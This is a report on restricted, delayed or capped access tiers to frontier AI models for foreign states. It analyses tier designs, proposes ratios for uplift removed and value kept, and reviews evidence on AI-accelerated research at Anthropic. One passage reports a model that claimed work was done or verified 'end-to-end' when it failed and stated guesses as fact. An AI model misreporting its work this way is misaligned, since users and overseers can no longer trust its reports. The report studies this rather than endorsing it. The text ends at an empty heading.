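# Delayed and restricted access to frontier AI models for foreign recipients

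## What is a restricted access tier, and why would a state offer one?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose performance is at or near the best of its time. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models, and much of the world depends on those companies for access. A restricted access tier is a form of access that the owner of a frontier model deliberately makes older, weaker or scarcer than the best it offers. Such a tier appeals to governments that want foreign hospitals, banks and software firms to use advanced AI but do not want to help foreign laboratories build a competing model.

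The provider is the state or company that controls the model and decides who may use it. The recipient is the foreign state or firm that receives the offer. In the United States, the government and companies increasingly share the provider's role. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unresolved whether the administration's unpublished framework for new models ruled out sharing them with foreign governments. A recipient that has a contract with a company may therefore also need the consent of the US government, which is not a party to the contract.

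### Hosted access and model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever holds them can run the model. Under hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's machines, and the recipient sends requests and receives answers over the internet. The requests often go through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. Because every request passes through the provider's systems, the provider can update the model, monitor or limit its use, or withdraw access.

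A state that hands over a model's weights gives up most of its control over how the model is used. A recipient with enough hardware can run its copy for as long as it likes, and can usually remove usage caps or built-in refusals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a joint AI project among US allies, describes two ways to provide access to the finished model. Users in member states could call it directly through an API, or, as a halfway arrangement, the project could transfer it to a licensed body in a member state, which would run the API for local users. The transfer would improve speed and efficiency, but the project would have to trust the licensee's security, and presumably the licensee's government too.

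Foreign users have already lost hosted access to frontier models. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not verify nationality in real time.

Before 2026, access was close to a yes-or-no matter. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), recorded that in January 2025 OpenAI excluded Belarus, China, North Korea, Iran, Russia, Syria and Venezuela. Customers in most other countries could buy the same subscription at the same price. A restricted tier falls between full access and none, and the European Union effectively had one in the summer of 2026. A European Commission spokesperson quoted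 in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) said the bloc had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber but was still seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos.

### Four designs

A provider could build a tier in four main ways, and could combine them.

| Design | What the recipient gets | Intended brake on rival AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | An older model, some months after the provider began using it | The provider's own researchers always have something better |
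| Limited autonomy | A current model that must hand back to a person after a short stretch of work | Long, unattended research jobs stay out of reach |
| Limited volume | A current model with a cap on total use | Large experiments and bulk data generation hit the cap |
| Blocked AI research | A current model that will not help to build AI | AI developers get little help, while other users notice little |

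Almost nobody outside a laboratory gets its newest model on the first day, so a delay must be measured from a stated starting point. Here, the lag is the time between the provider's first use of a model and its release to the recipient. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a US executive order under which developers voluntarily give the government a preview of certain models before any "trusted partner" sees them. *Model access for third parties*, an essay about outside safety researchers, guesses that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months. If that is right, a six-month lag counted from the provider's first use might leave foreign recipients roughly level with American customers, while six months counted from public release would put them nine to twelve months behind the provider's own staff.

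Limits on autonomy matter because of coding agents, models that write, run and correct code over many steps with little human help. A limited agent could still fix a function or explain an error, but it could not complete a day-long experiment by itself. Companies already limit the volume of use for commercial reasons. Dennis and colleagues give the example of Google's free API for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which allowed 50 requests a day in January 2025. Blocking the use of a model for AI research relies on classifiers, small automated systems that check each request and reject those in a restricted category.

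Delay is the only one of these designs that would still work if the recipient had the model's weights, because the model would still be an old one, though the recipient can train it further. The other designs all require the provider to see and control each request, so discussion of restricted tiers mostly assumes that the provider hosts the model.

### The bargain

Under many plans for governing advanced AI, states would accept burdensome limits, such as inspections or a halt to their most ambitious development. Each state has a reason to stay out and let others accept those limits. Dennis and colleagues add that states with weaker AI industries may refuse to join if they think the rules would keep those industries weak.

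Access to good models is one way to reward such states. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, includes sharing AI resources and technologies among the incentives for countries behind the frontier. It also cites research which found that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. This gives some support to using hosted access as an incentive, because the provider can stop it when a member breaks the rules.

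A penalty for staying out would make the offer more attractive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes restrictions on research that contributes to frontier AI, with export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment aimed mainly at states outside the agreement. A government would then choose between joining and having AI it can use, or staying out and being short of hardware. Under such an agreement, members would give up little more by accepting a tier that blocks AI research, since they would already have promised to give up much of that work.

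The difficulty with offering access to a frontier model is that the recipient can also use it for AI research. Research uplift is the factor by which access to a model speeds up the recipient's own AI development, and it can arise in at least two ways. The model can write training code or run experiments. The recipient can also train another model on its answers, a practice called distillation. Dennis and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which developers with powerful models can generate better artificial data, which helps them build better models. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, warn that it may be difficult to protect a widely deployed model from imitation.

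Access can therefore make a state either less or more likely to race. It makes losing less harmful, because a state that gives up its own programme still gets useful AI, and this should make racing less attractive. But access may also narrow the gap between the states. Some formal models of AI competition imply that a state far enough behind will choose not to compete, and Dennis and colleagues note that sharing technology with such a state could raise its chance of winning enough to bring it back into the race. A restricted tier is an attempt to give the recipient useful AI without helping it catch up. Whether that is possible depends on how far economic use and AI research rely on different abilities of the same model, and for coding agents in particular those abilities seem to overlap heavily.

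The offer is also worth only as much as it adds to what the recipient could get anyway. The recipient's outside option, the best model it can use without the deal, will usually be an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights the developer has published. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 models in this form in April 2026, at about a seventh of the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. ORF Middle East reported that US government evaluators judged V4 to be about eight months behind the American frontier. A provider offering a year-old model that spring would therefore have been offering something worse than V4, which anyone could download.

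Restrictions cost the provider money too. Dean Ball, a policy writer quoted in Willison (2026), argues that AI companies have only a narrow window to earn good margins on a model before competitors match it, and that the American data-centre boom is premised on having customers around the world. A long delay in foreign access would cost the provider foreign sales during that window.

### Sharing benefits and sharing power

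Writers on AI diplomacy distinguish benefit-sharing from power-sharing. Benefit-sharing gives the recipient something valuable without greatly changing its power relative to the provider. The standard example is money, and another is monitored access to an advanced model. Power-sharing changes the balance of power, for example by giving the recipient a frontier model's weights, unmonitored use of the best systems, or a veto over how the provider develops its next model. The line is blurry, because a large enough payment that the provider can never take back starts to look like a transfer of power.

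By this standard, a restricted tier is benefit-sharing by design, which limits what a state can get in return for offering it. Suppose the United States wanted China to stop developing its most advanced AI. China would be giving up something it could not quickly rebuild in return for a service that Washington could switch off within hours. It might reasonably ask for a share of control instead. Uppsala University (2026) makes a similar distinction in discussing a multinational AI partnership. Unlike customers on a restricted tier, the partnership's members would have influence over how it develops, trains and controls its models, as well as guaranteed access to them.

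Some people who favour benefit-sharing would object to restricted tiers on principle. Dennis and colleagues identify technological self-determination, a country's capacity to develop and regulate technology for its own purposes, as one motive for sharing. They warn that conditions such as a ban on developing competing models could undermine this capacity. For the provider, however, the purpose of a restricted tier is to hold back competing models. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* is pessimistic because earlier international schemes, in global health and space for instance, rarely reduced imbalances of power. That record is a serious objection if the aim is equality, but a weaker one if the aim is to get signatures on a safety agreement, which a provider might achieve while keeping the imbalance.

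### Who has actually specified a tier?

Most of the literature recommends attaching conditions to access, but few sources describe exactly what a conditional product would look like.

Ho and colleagues propose a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international public-private partnership that would buy or develop advanced AI and distribute it to members. It would be modelled partly on Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries, and on the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank. Membership could reward states that adopt stricter regulation or restrict military AI, and the Collaborative might have to exclude states likely to use the technology for non-peaceful ends. These conditions govern who can join, so the proposal implies a tier only in the sense that members would have access and non-members would not.

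Dennis and colleagues come closer, suggesting that if the United States had an extremely dominant position in AI, it might offer competitors "restricted and conditional forms of benefit sharing" to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests are safe. They do not specify the restrictions. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Oxford's AI governance initiative, has three pillars: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the proliferation of dangerous capabilities. Promising both technology transfer and non-proliferation implies holding something back. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo drawing on a June 2026 workshop, raises the possibility of "assured access" to frontier AI in exchange for safety and security commitments, but it does not include a product design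 either.

The closest thing to a specification for foreign governments is a list of possible settings for American offers. A provider could share a model one to three generations behind its best, run it more slowly, cap how many copies run at once, filter its answers, and monitor use in real time or through audits. The list covers delay and volume fairly directly, and filters could block use of the model for AI research. It does not limit how long a model may work alone, and "one to three generations" could mean a few months or a few years.

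Detailed tier schemes exist for a different purpose. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) sets out three tiers: a deliberately limited model for learning that people may use anonymously, a stronger model below the frontier for registered researchers and developers, and frontier systems for vetted organisations and purposes. Its rule is that access should narrow as capability, autonomy and potential for harm increase. The provider sorts users by identity and purpose and does not treat foreigners separately, so the scheme gives little guidance on what a state should offer a competitor.

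Treaty designers have been far more exact about training than about access, which has no comparably settled measure. Scholefield and colleagues list proposals to regulate models trained with more than a set number of floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure training. The proposed thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25.

### Four kinds of recipient

Uplift multiplies existing effort, so a model that doubles the speed of AI research greatly helps a state with thousands of researchers and large stocks of chips, but does little for a state with neither. Dennis and colleagues make the related point that AI resources depend on one another, so any one of them alone brings limited value. The concern about research uplift therefore varies greatly with the recipient.

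A rival with its own frontier labs is the hardest case, because a generous tier would carry the most risk for the provider and a weak one would be worth the least to the recipient. For the United States today, that rival is China. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) projected that Chinese companies would spend nearly $100 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and American companies more than $300 billion. Even a small boost to an effort of that size could matter. China also has good models of its own, so a weak tier would add little for it.

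An ally with some AI labs raises a milder version of the same worry. In January 2025 Dennis and colleagues named France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as countries whose companies were pursuing frontier capabilities. Such a country could use access to catch up commercially, or its labs could leak what they learn to a rival. But it also has things to trade. Tom Reed, summarising an interview with the policy writer Anton Leicht, describes deals in which allies supply computing power in return for access. Leicht estimates that an allied frontier model would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. Few allies would become rivals alone at that price, but several might do so together, and putting them on a poor tier would give them a reason to try.

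If a state has no frontier effort, there is little risk that it will use access directly for its own frontier research. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 percent and judges that mid-sized economies cannot overcome the barriers through national efforts alone. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* advises such countries against building frontier models at all costs, and recommends importing the best AI from several suppliers while keeping some less advanced capacity at home. The remaining risk is that somebody passes the access on. For example, the government might tolerate a company that resells its access to another state that would train a frontier model.

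Private firms don't fit neatly into these categories. When G7 leaders discussed wider access to advanced American models in June 2026, a diplomatic source told Reuters that the "trusted partners" could be countries or companies (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). Anthropic had by then given Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries, including health, power and water bodies that wanted to scan their own systems for weaknesses. A water company has no AI model to improve, wherever it is based, but an AI start-up in a friendly country may have one, as may a cloud company that rents out chips. The provider has to ask what a firm does, who owns it, and whether its home government could compel it to share what it has.

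## How is a tier judged, and how much can access speed up AI research?

A provider choosing between, for example, a six-month delay and a cap on use has to ask how much help with AI research each one withholds and how much economic benefit each still delivers. The proposals described so far contain no measure of either. This report introduces the two ratios below, and later sections use them to compare designs.

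### Uplift removed and value kept

Let g be the speed of the recipient's AI research with full access to the provider's models, gT its speed on the restricted tier, and g0 its speed with only the outside option, where 1 is the speed without any AI help. Let v, vT and v0 be the economic value the recipient gets from AI in the same three situations. The value can be in any unit, such as dollars or hours saved, because the units cancel.

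Uplift removed: S = (g − gT) / (g − g0)

Value kept: K = (vT − v0) / (v − v0)

Both ratios run from 0 to 1, because a recipient that finds the tier worse than its outside option will use the outside option. S is 0 and K is 1 with full access, and S is 1 and K is 0 with no deal, so they sum to 1 in both cases.

S + K is also 1 if the provider merely rations full access. If the recipient can use the best model on a random half of its working days and falls back on an open-weight model for the rest, it loses half of the research uplift and half of the extra value, so S and K are both 0.5. If the provider allows one day in five, S is 0.8 and K is 0.2. A tier with S + K = 1 therefore does no better than rationing. A design separates AI research from ordinary use to the extent that S + K exceeds 1. A perfect design, which gave no help with research and left all other use intact, would score 2.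 A score below 1 means that the tier hurts ordinary users more than researchers, and rationing would be better.

The sum of S and K isn't enough to rank tiers. A tier with S = 0.95 and K = 0.15 has the same sum as one with S = 0.30 and K = 0.80, but a provider might offer the first to a rival and the second to an ally. Scores also apply only to a particular recipient at a particular time. When somebody publishes a better open-weight model, g0 and v0 rise, so full access adds less uplift and less value than before. An unchanged tier then removes a larger share of that uplift and keeps a smaller share of that value. If the open-weight model matches full access, the provider has nothing left to withhold, and both ratios are undefined because they become zero divided by zero.

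### Why faster work does not mean equally faster progress

A research project might take 100 days without AI, with people spending 50 days writing and debugging code and 50 days waiting for training runs to finish. A model that triples coding speed cuts the first 50 days to about 17. The project then takes about 67 days, so the research goes 1.5 times as fast.

In general, if a model speeds up a share f of research time by a factor u, and the rest waits on computing power, then:

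Research speed = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/u)

The denominator is the time the project now takes, as a fraction of the original. Even a model that coded instantly would leave the 50 days of waiting, so with f = 0.5 the project's speed could never exceed twice the original. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its own models, applies the law to organisations. In its example, human review became a new bottleneck as engineers began to produce much more code with AI.

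The formula treats the waiting time as fixed, so it probably understates how much AI can speed up research. A model that makes training code more efficient also shortens the wait, and researchers can do other work while a run finishes. The formula also leaves out distillation, which helps a recipient even if its staff work no faster. A tier could therefore score well on S as calculated here and still let a recipient gain a good deal of capability through distillation.

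### A worked example

Take a recipient with f = 0.5. All the figures for coding speed and value in this example are invented.

| | Speed of coding (u) | Research speed | Economic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 3 | 1.50 | 100 |
| Restricted tier | 1.5 | 1.20 | 70 |
| Outside option | 1.25 | 1.11 | 55 |

Full access would raise research speed by 0.39 over the outside option, and the tier removes 0.30 of that 0.39, so S is about 0.77. Full access would add 45 units of value, of which the tier leaves 15, so K is about 0.33 and the sum is about 1.10. The tier separates the two uses, but only slightly, because it removes 77 percent of the uplift, while rationing full access to keep the same third of the value would remove two thirds.

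At these speeds, a recipient with full access would do in one year the research that would take it 18 months unaided. It would do 14.4 months' worth on the tier and 13.3 with the outside option. Compared with the outside option, the tier therefore adds about one month of research a year, while full access would add nearly five.

An evaluator who used the speed of coding in the ratio instead of the speed of research would get S = 0.86 and a sum of 1.19, and would think the tier separated the two uses almost twice as well as it does. This is a practical problem because most of the available measurements are of coding.

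### The developer trials

The cleanest way to measure u is to give people real tasks and decide at random when they may use AI. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, did this in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects, who supplied 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of them an hour or two long. For each task, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent longer), although the developers had expected it to make them faster. This puts u at about 0.84.

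METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, supplying more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. With AI, the returning developers took 18 percent less time on tasks (interval: 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new ones took 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more). The central estimates correspond to u of roughly 1.2 and 1.04, but both intervals include zero effect.

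METR considers the second set of numbers unreliable and probably too low. By late 2025, many developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, so some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged participation. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them by hand. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, which are the tasks on which u is largest. Developers who ran several agents at once also could not easily say how long any one task had taken.

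In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous analyst TFD (2026) looked for larger effects in the same data. The speed-up was 6 percent across the sample, but TFD estimated 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25 percent for the developer who gained most. This suggests that the gains varied less than developers' own accounts imply, though no reanalysis can include the tasks that developers never submitted.

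The trials are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable than those the developers used. They also measured maintenance of open-source software, which is closer to ordinary economic use than to AI research. They still show that people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. METR's plans for better experiments include giving every developer the same task. A provider could adapt that design to measure all three values of u by comparing its full model, a proposed tier and an open-weight model on the same tasks.

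### Faster work inside a leading laboratory

Anthropic's figures for its own staff are much higher. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and in May the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into its main codebase. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as without any AI.

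The 2025 trial gives some reason to doubt surveys of this kind. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and recommended a bigger sample, different framing and more detailed response options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat lower than fourfold.

Even if the fourfold figure were right, AI progress would not necessarily have quadrupled. When Anthropic published a similar survey figure in April, it estimated that its overall progress had sped up by a factor of less than 2. The formula can account for both numbers. With u = 4, research speed stays below 2 as long as f is less than two thirds. With f = 0.5, it is 1.6, and raising u to 8 would increase it only to 1.78.

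Part of the difference comes from the kind of work that models do well. In a standard Anthropic test, a model must speed up the training code for a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading these multiples as real training speed-ups, since they depend on how inefficient the starting code is. They also depend on hardware. Mythos Preview's published score was 42, but it scored 61 when Anthropic reran the test on a fixed type of processor.

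That task has a clear goal and quick feedback. Deciding what to try next is harder to automate. Anthropic's researchers picked 129 moments in real work sessions when a person had gone down an unhelpful path, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. In 64 percent of cases, a separate model that could see how the session turned out preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's. But on another 127 moments when the human's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time.

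Checking a model's work also takes human time. Anthropic searched 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5 for clear mistakes. It found 41 in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact and 16 in which it reported work as done or verified when it was not. In one case, the model told a user that a reporting workflow was verified "end-to-end", but the workflow failed as soon as the user ran it. Time spent dealing with such errors reduces the share of the workday that AI speeds up.

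### Anthropic's test for a doubling of its pace

Anthropic also tries to measure the speed of AI progress itself. Its framework for severe risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for automated AI research. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically for reasons probably related to automation. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress that it can attribute to AI.

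Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published with the models in June, describes three checks. The first uses an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number per model. Mythos 5 scored 161.3 and Mythos Preview 158.9, both about equally far above the line traced by earlier models. If gains were compounding, Mythos 5 should have been further above the line, so Anthropic read the result as evidence against continuing acceleration. The second check uses internal measures of productivity and AI use, mostly unpublished. According to Anthropic, these showed a meaningful acceleration that was still "well short" of a doubling and came mainly in engineering execution, with less in research judgement. The third used a set of automated research tasks. Mythos 5 had already passed the human-level thresholds on all but one, so the tasks could no longer rule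 anything out, but its scores were in line with the trend.

Anthropic had dropped the automated tasks by the time it published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1. It relied on the index and the internal measures, and again found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. But it was less sure than before, reporting early signs of potential acceleration and acknowledging that its indicators lag and would have trouble detecting a very recent change.

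Anthropic used a new test called CoBench to judge the other condition, the replacement of staff. The test places a model in a past snapshot of the company's systems, with the code, logs and internal messages of the time, and the model has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85 percent. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, gives scores of 50.3 percent for Mythos 5 and 62.8 percent for an internal system called Model 2. METR reached a similar conclusion in its testing for the September system card. Mythos 5.1 did very well on a contest to train a small model quickly, but worse than experts on open-ended research and conceptual argument. METR judged it unlikely that the model could reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

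AI can come close to doubling a company's research pace while still being far from able to replace its researchers. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

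### The outside estimate of November 2026

The most thorough measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

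The main evidence was the index that Anthropic uses in its own test. METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

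So Anthropic and METR drew different conclusions from the same index. In September Anthropic thought that Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump, after which progress continued at the old rate on a higher line. METR, with later data and unreleased models, saw a steeper line. With only a handful of frontier models, a jump and a change of slope are hard to tell apart. Anthropic's interval for Mythos 5.1 ran from 158.2 to 169.0, while its central score was only 1.3 points above that of its predecessor at the frontier, Claude Opus 5. (Some of that error is probably common to both models and would cancel in a comparison.)

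According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and that other factors were probably more important in late 2025. A new training method can also speed up progress across the industry. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

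If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused four fifths of the increase, AI alone raised it to about 1.7. The formula gives the same result if staff work four times as fast on 56 percent of their research time, or 2.5 times as fast on 70 percent of it. Either is believable for a company with plenty of computing power. METR's baseline years already included some AI help, so the pace would be somewhat higher when compared with no AI at all.

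Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Anthropic may be right, and a provider that wanted to publish the evidence behind its tiers would face the same problem.

Whether Anthropic has passed its own threshold is disputed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that the policy in force since July requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the speedup to be plausibly linked to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has met both conditions. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It did not declare the threshold met when it released Mythos 5.2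 in November, a decision Mowshowitz (2026) objects to in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. For judging a tier, the size of the speedup matters more than whether it meets the threshold, because access that let a rival progress at 1.7 times the earlier rate would already be worth withholding.

### What carries over to a recipient

None of these studies measures S, or even g, for a foreign recipient. The developer trials and staff surveys compare AI with no AI, and the index compares this year with previous years. Measuring S requires comparing the provider's best model with the outside option. If a laboratory could already work 1.5 times as fast with an open-weight model, and the provider's best model raised that to 1.7, the uplift would be 0.2, not 0.7. Leaving out the outside option overstates both the danger of full access and the value of every tier to the recipient.

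Anthropic's staff also have better tools than any customer, because they use models before release and some that the company will never release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that the company did not plan to release Model 2, although the model appeared to be stronger than Mythos. A recipient with full access to everything Anthropic sells would still lack Model 2, and would also need to build the software and working habits that let hundreds of people use agents well.

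A shortage of chips should reduce the uplift further. Suppose a recipient's researchers spend 80 percent of their time waiting on computing power, so f is 0.2. A model that triples their speed on the remaining work makes their research only 1.15 times as fast, compared with 1.5 times at f = 0.5, and no increase in coding speed could take them past 1.25 times. S changes little with f. With the coding speeds of the worked example, the tier would remove 73 percent of the uplift at f = 0.2 and 82 percent at f = 0.8. The loss in research speed, however, would be 0.08 at f = 0.2 and 0.78 at f = 0.8. A provider should therefore look at g − gT as well as at S, because a strict tier may prevent only a very small speedup.

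An important exception is a model that can make the recipient's training code more efficient, because each chip then does more work and researchers wait less for experiments. Suppose that in the case with f = 0.2 a model also lets the recipient's experiments finish 1.5 times as fast. Research speed then rises from 1.15 to 1.67, more than the better-equipped laboratory gets from faster coding alone. The 1.5 is an invented figure, but making training code faster is one of the tasks on which Anthropic's models improved most. Recipients that export controls have left short of chips, most obviously Chinese laboratories, would have a strong reason to use a model this way.

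Fewer and less experienced researchers would probably also get less from each hour with a model. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 coding sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 and found that Claude did more work per instruction for people with more expertise in the subject. It also found that people still made most of the planning decisions in a typical session. A small team without frontier experience would know less about what to ask for, though the study found that people in every major occupation could succeed at coding tasks.

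On the other hand, a recipient that is catching up has an easier research problem than the leader. Anthropic's researchers must work out which ideas are worth trying, and their models are still weak at that. A follower often knows that a result is possible and roughly what it looks like, perhaps because the leader has described it or an open-weight model already shows it. More of the follower's work is then reaching a known target with a measurable score, which current models do best. This would raise f, so the leader's own speed-up is not a safe upper limit for everyone else, although no trial has tested this.

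It seems reasonable to assume that full access would let a rival with large laboratories and enough chips do research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast as it could with no AI. The lower end is close to METR's more cautious figures, and the upper end is slightly above the AI share of its central estimate. For a small laboratory that mostly waits for chips, 1.1 to 1.25 is more likely, unless it uses the model to make its computing more efficient. These are rough guesses about g alone. The uplift that a tier could remove is smaller, because the recipient would keep whatever uplift its outside option provides.

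## What does a delay of three, six or twelve months achieve?

Delayed access is the simplest tier to run. The provider keeps a list of the models that the recipient's account may call, and adds each new model once it reaches a set age. Nobody has to inspect the recipient's requests or decide which count as AI research. Hospitals and AI laboratories get the same older model, with all its features. But the provider has to keep older models running after its other customers have switched to newer ones, which uses chips that could serve the newer models.

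### When does the clock start?

A lag starts when the provider first uses a model, and only the provider knows that date. The date also depends partly on what counts as first use, because a company may try several unfinished versions on its own work before it settles on one. Anyone can check when a model was publicly released, but recent models have not always had a single release date. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, suspended it after the US directive of June 12 and restored it on July 1. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners on June 26 and held back the wider release at the government's request. A three-month delay for Fable 5 could therefore have ended on September 9 or October 1.

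The starting point matters even more for a model that the provider does not plan to sell, such as Anthropic's Model 2. A foreign government would never receive such a model if the delay ran from public release, but if it ran from first use, the government would eventually receive a model that no American customer could buy. Few providers would agree to that, so a contract would probably count the delay from public release. The provider's own staff would then be ahead of the foreign government by more than the contractual delay, perhaps by three to six months more.

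### How much research uplift does a lag remove?

The essay on outside safety researchers that contains the three-to-six-month guess also includes a table of research uplift at different lags. The figures come from one possible scenario in the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI will automate AI research.

| Date | Newest model | Three-month lag | Six-month lag | Twelve-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
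| June 2028 | 2.8 | about 2 | about 1.5 | – |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 | about 1.8 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 | about 2.5 |

The essay puts question marks beside the 2 and the 1.5 and has no twelve-month column. The twelve-month figures come from reading further back along the same path, since a recipient on a lag uses the model that the provider had at an earlier date. The figure 84 appears twice because a recipient on a three-month lag has in May 2029 what the provider had in February.

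Each row marks a milestone in the forecast. In June 2028 the leading company has an Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this as AI so useful that the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. By February 2029 AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. By May it is superintelligent, meaning that its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional.

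A lag matters fairly little while progress is slow, but a great deal if it accelerates. If uplift doubles every d months, a lag of L months divides the recipient's uplift by 2^(L/d). Around June 2028, uplift on this path doubles every six or seven months, so a three-month lag leaves the recipient with about 70 percent of the provider's research speed. In the three months before February 2029, uplift doubles about every four weeks, and the same lag leaves the recipient with about 11 percent. In one month at that point, the provider would do as much research as unaided humans do in seven years, while the recipient would do as much as they do in nine months.

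The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines "uplift" as the factor by which AI speeds up AI software research at the leading project. This excludes progress from buying more chips. An uplift of 2 does not permanently double the rate of improvement, because discoveries get harder as the easier ones run out. The forecasters missed this in an earlier version.

The uplift figures already account for limits on computing power. In the model, research needs chips for experiments as well as labour, so better coding helps less and less as the project runs short of chips. The earlier version counted only labour, and adding experiments pushed the forecast date for automating coding back by about a year. Applying the previous section's waiting-time formula to these figures would count that limit twice.

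The model uses the leading project's limits, however, and most recipients have far fewer chips, so the same AI would usually speed up their research less. According to the essay, its table probably overstates the gap for safety researchers and other outsiders, because they work in areas where AI helps less. That caveat does not apply to a foreign AI laboratory, which does the kind of research that the model describes.

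### How far can the forecast be trusted?

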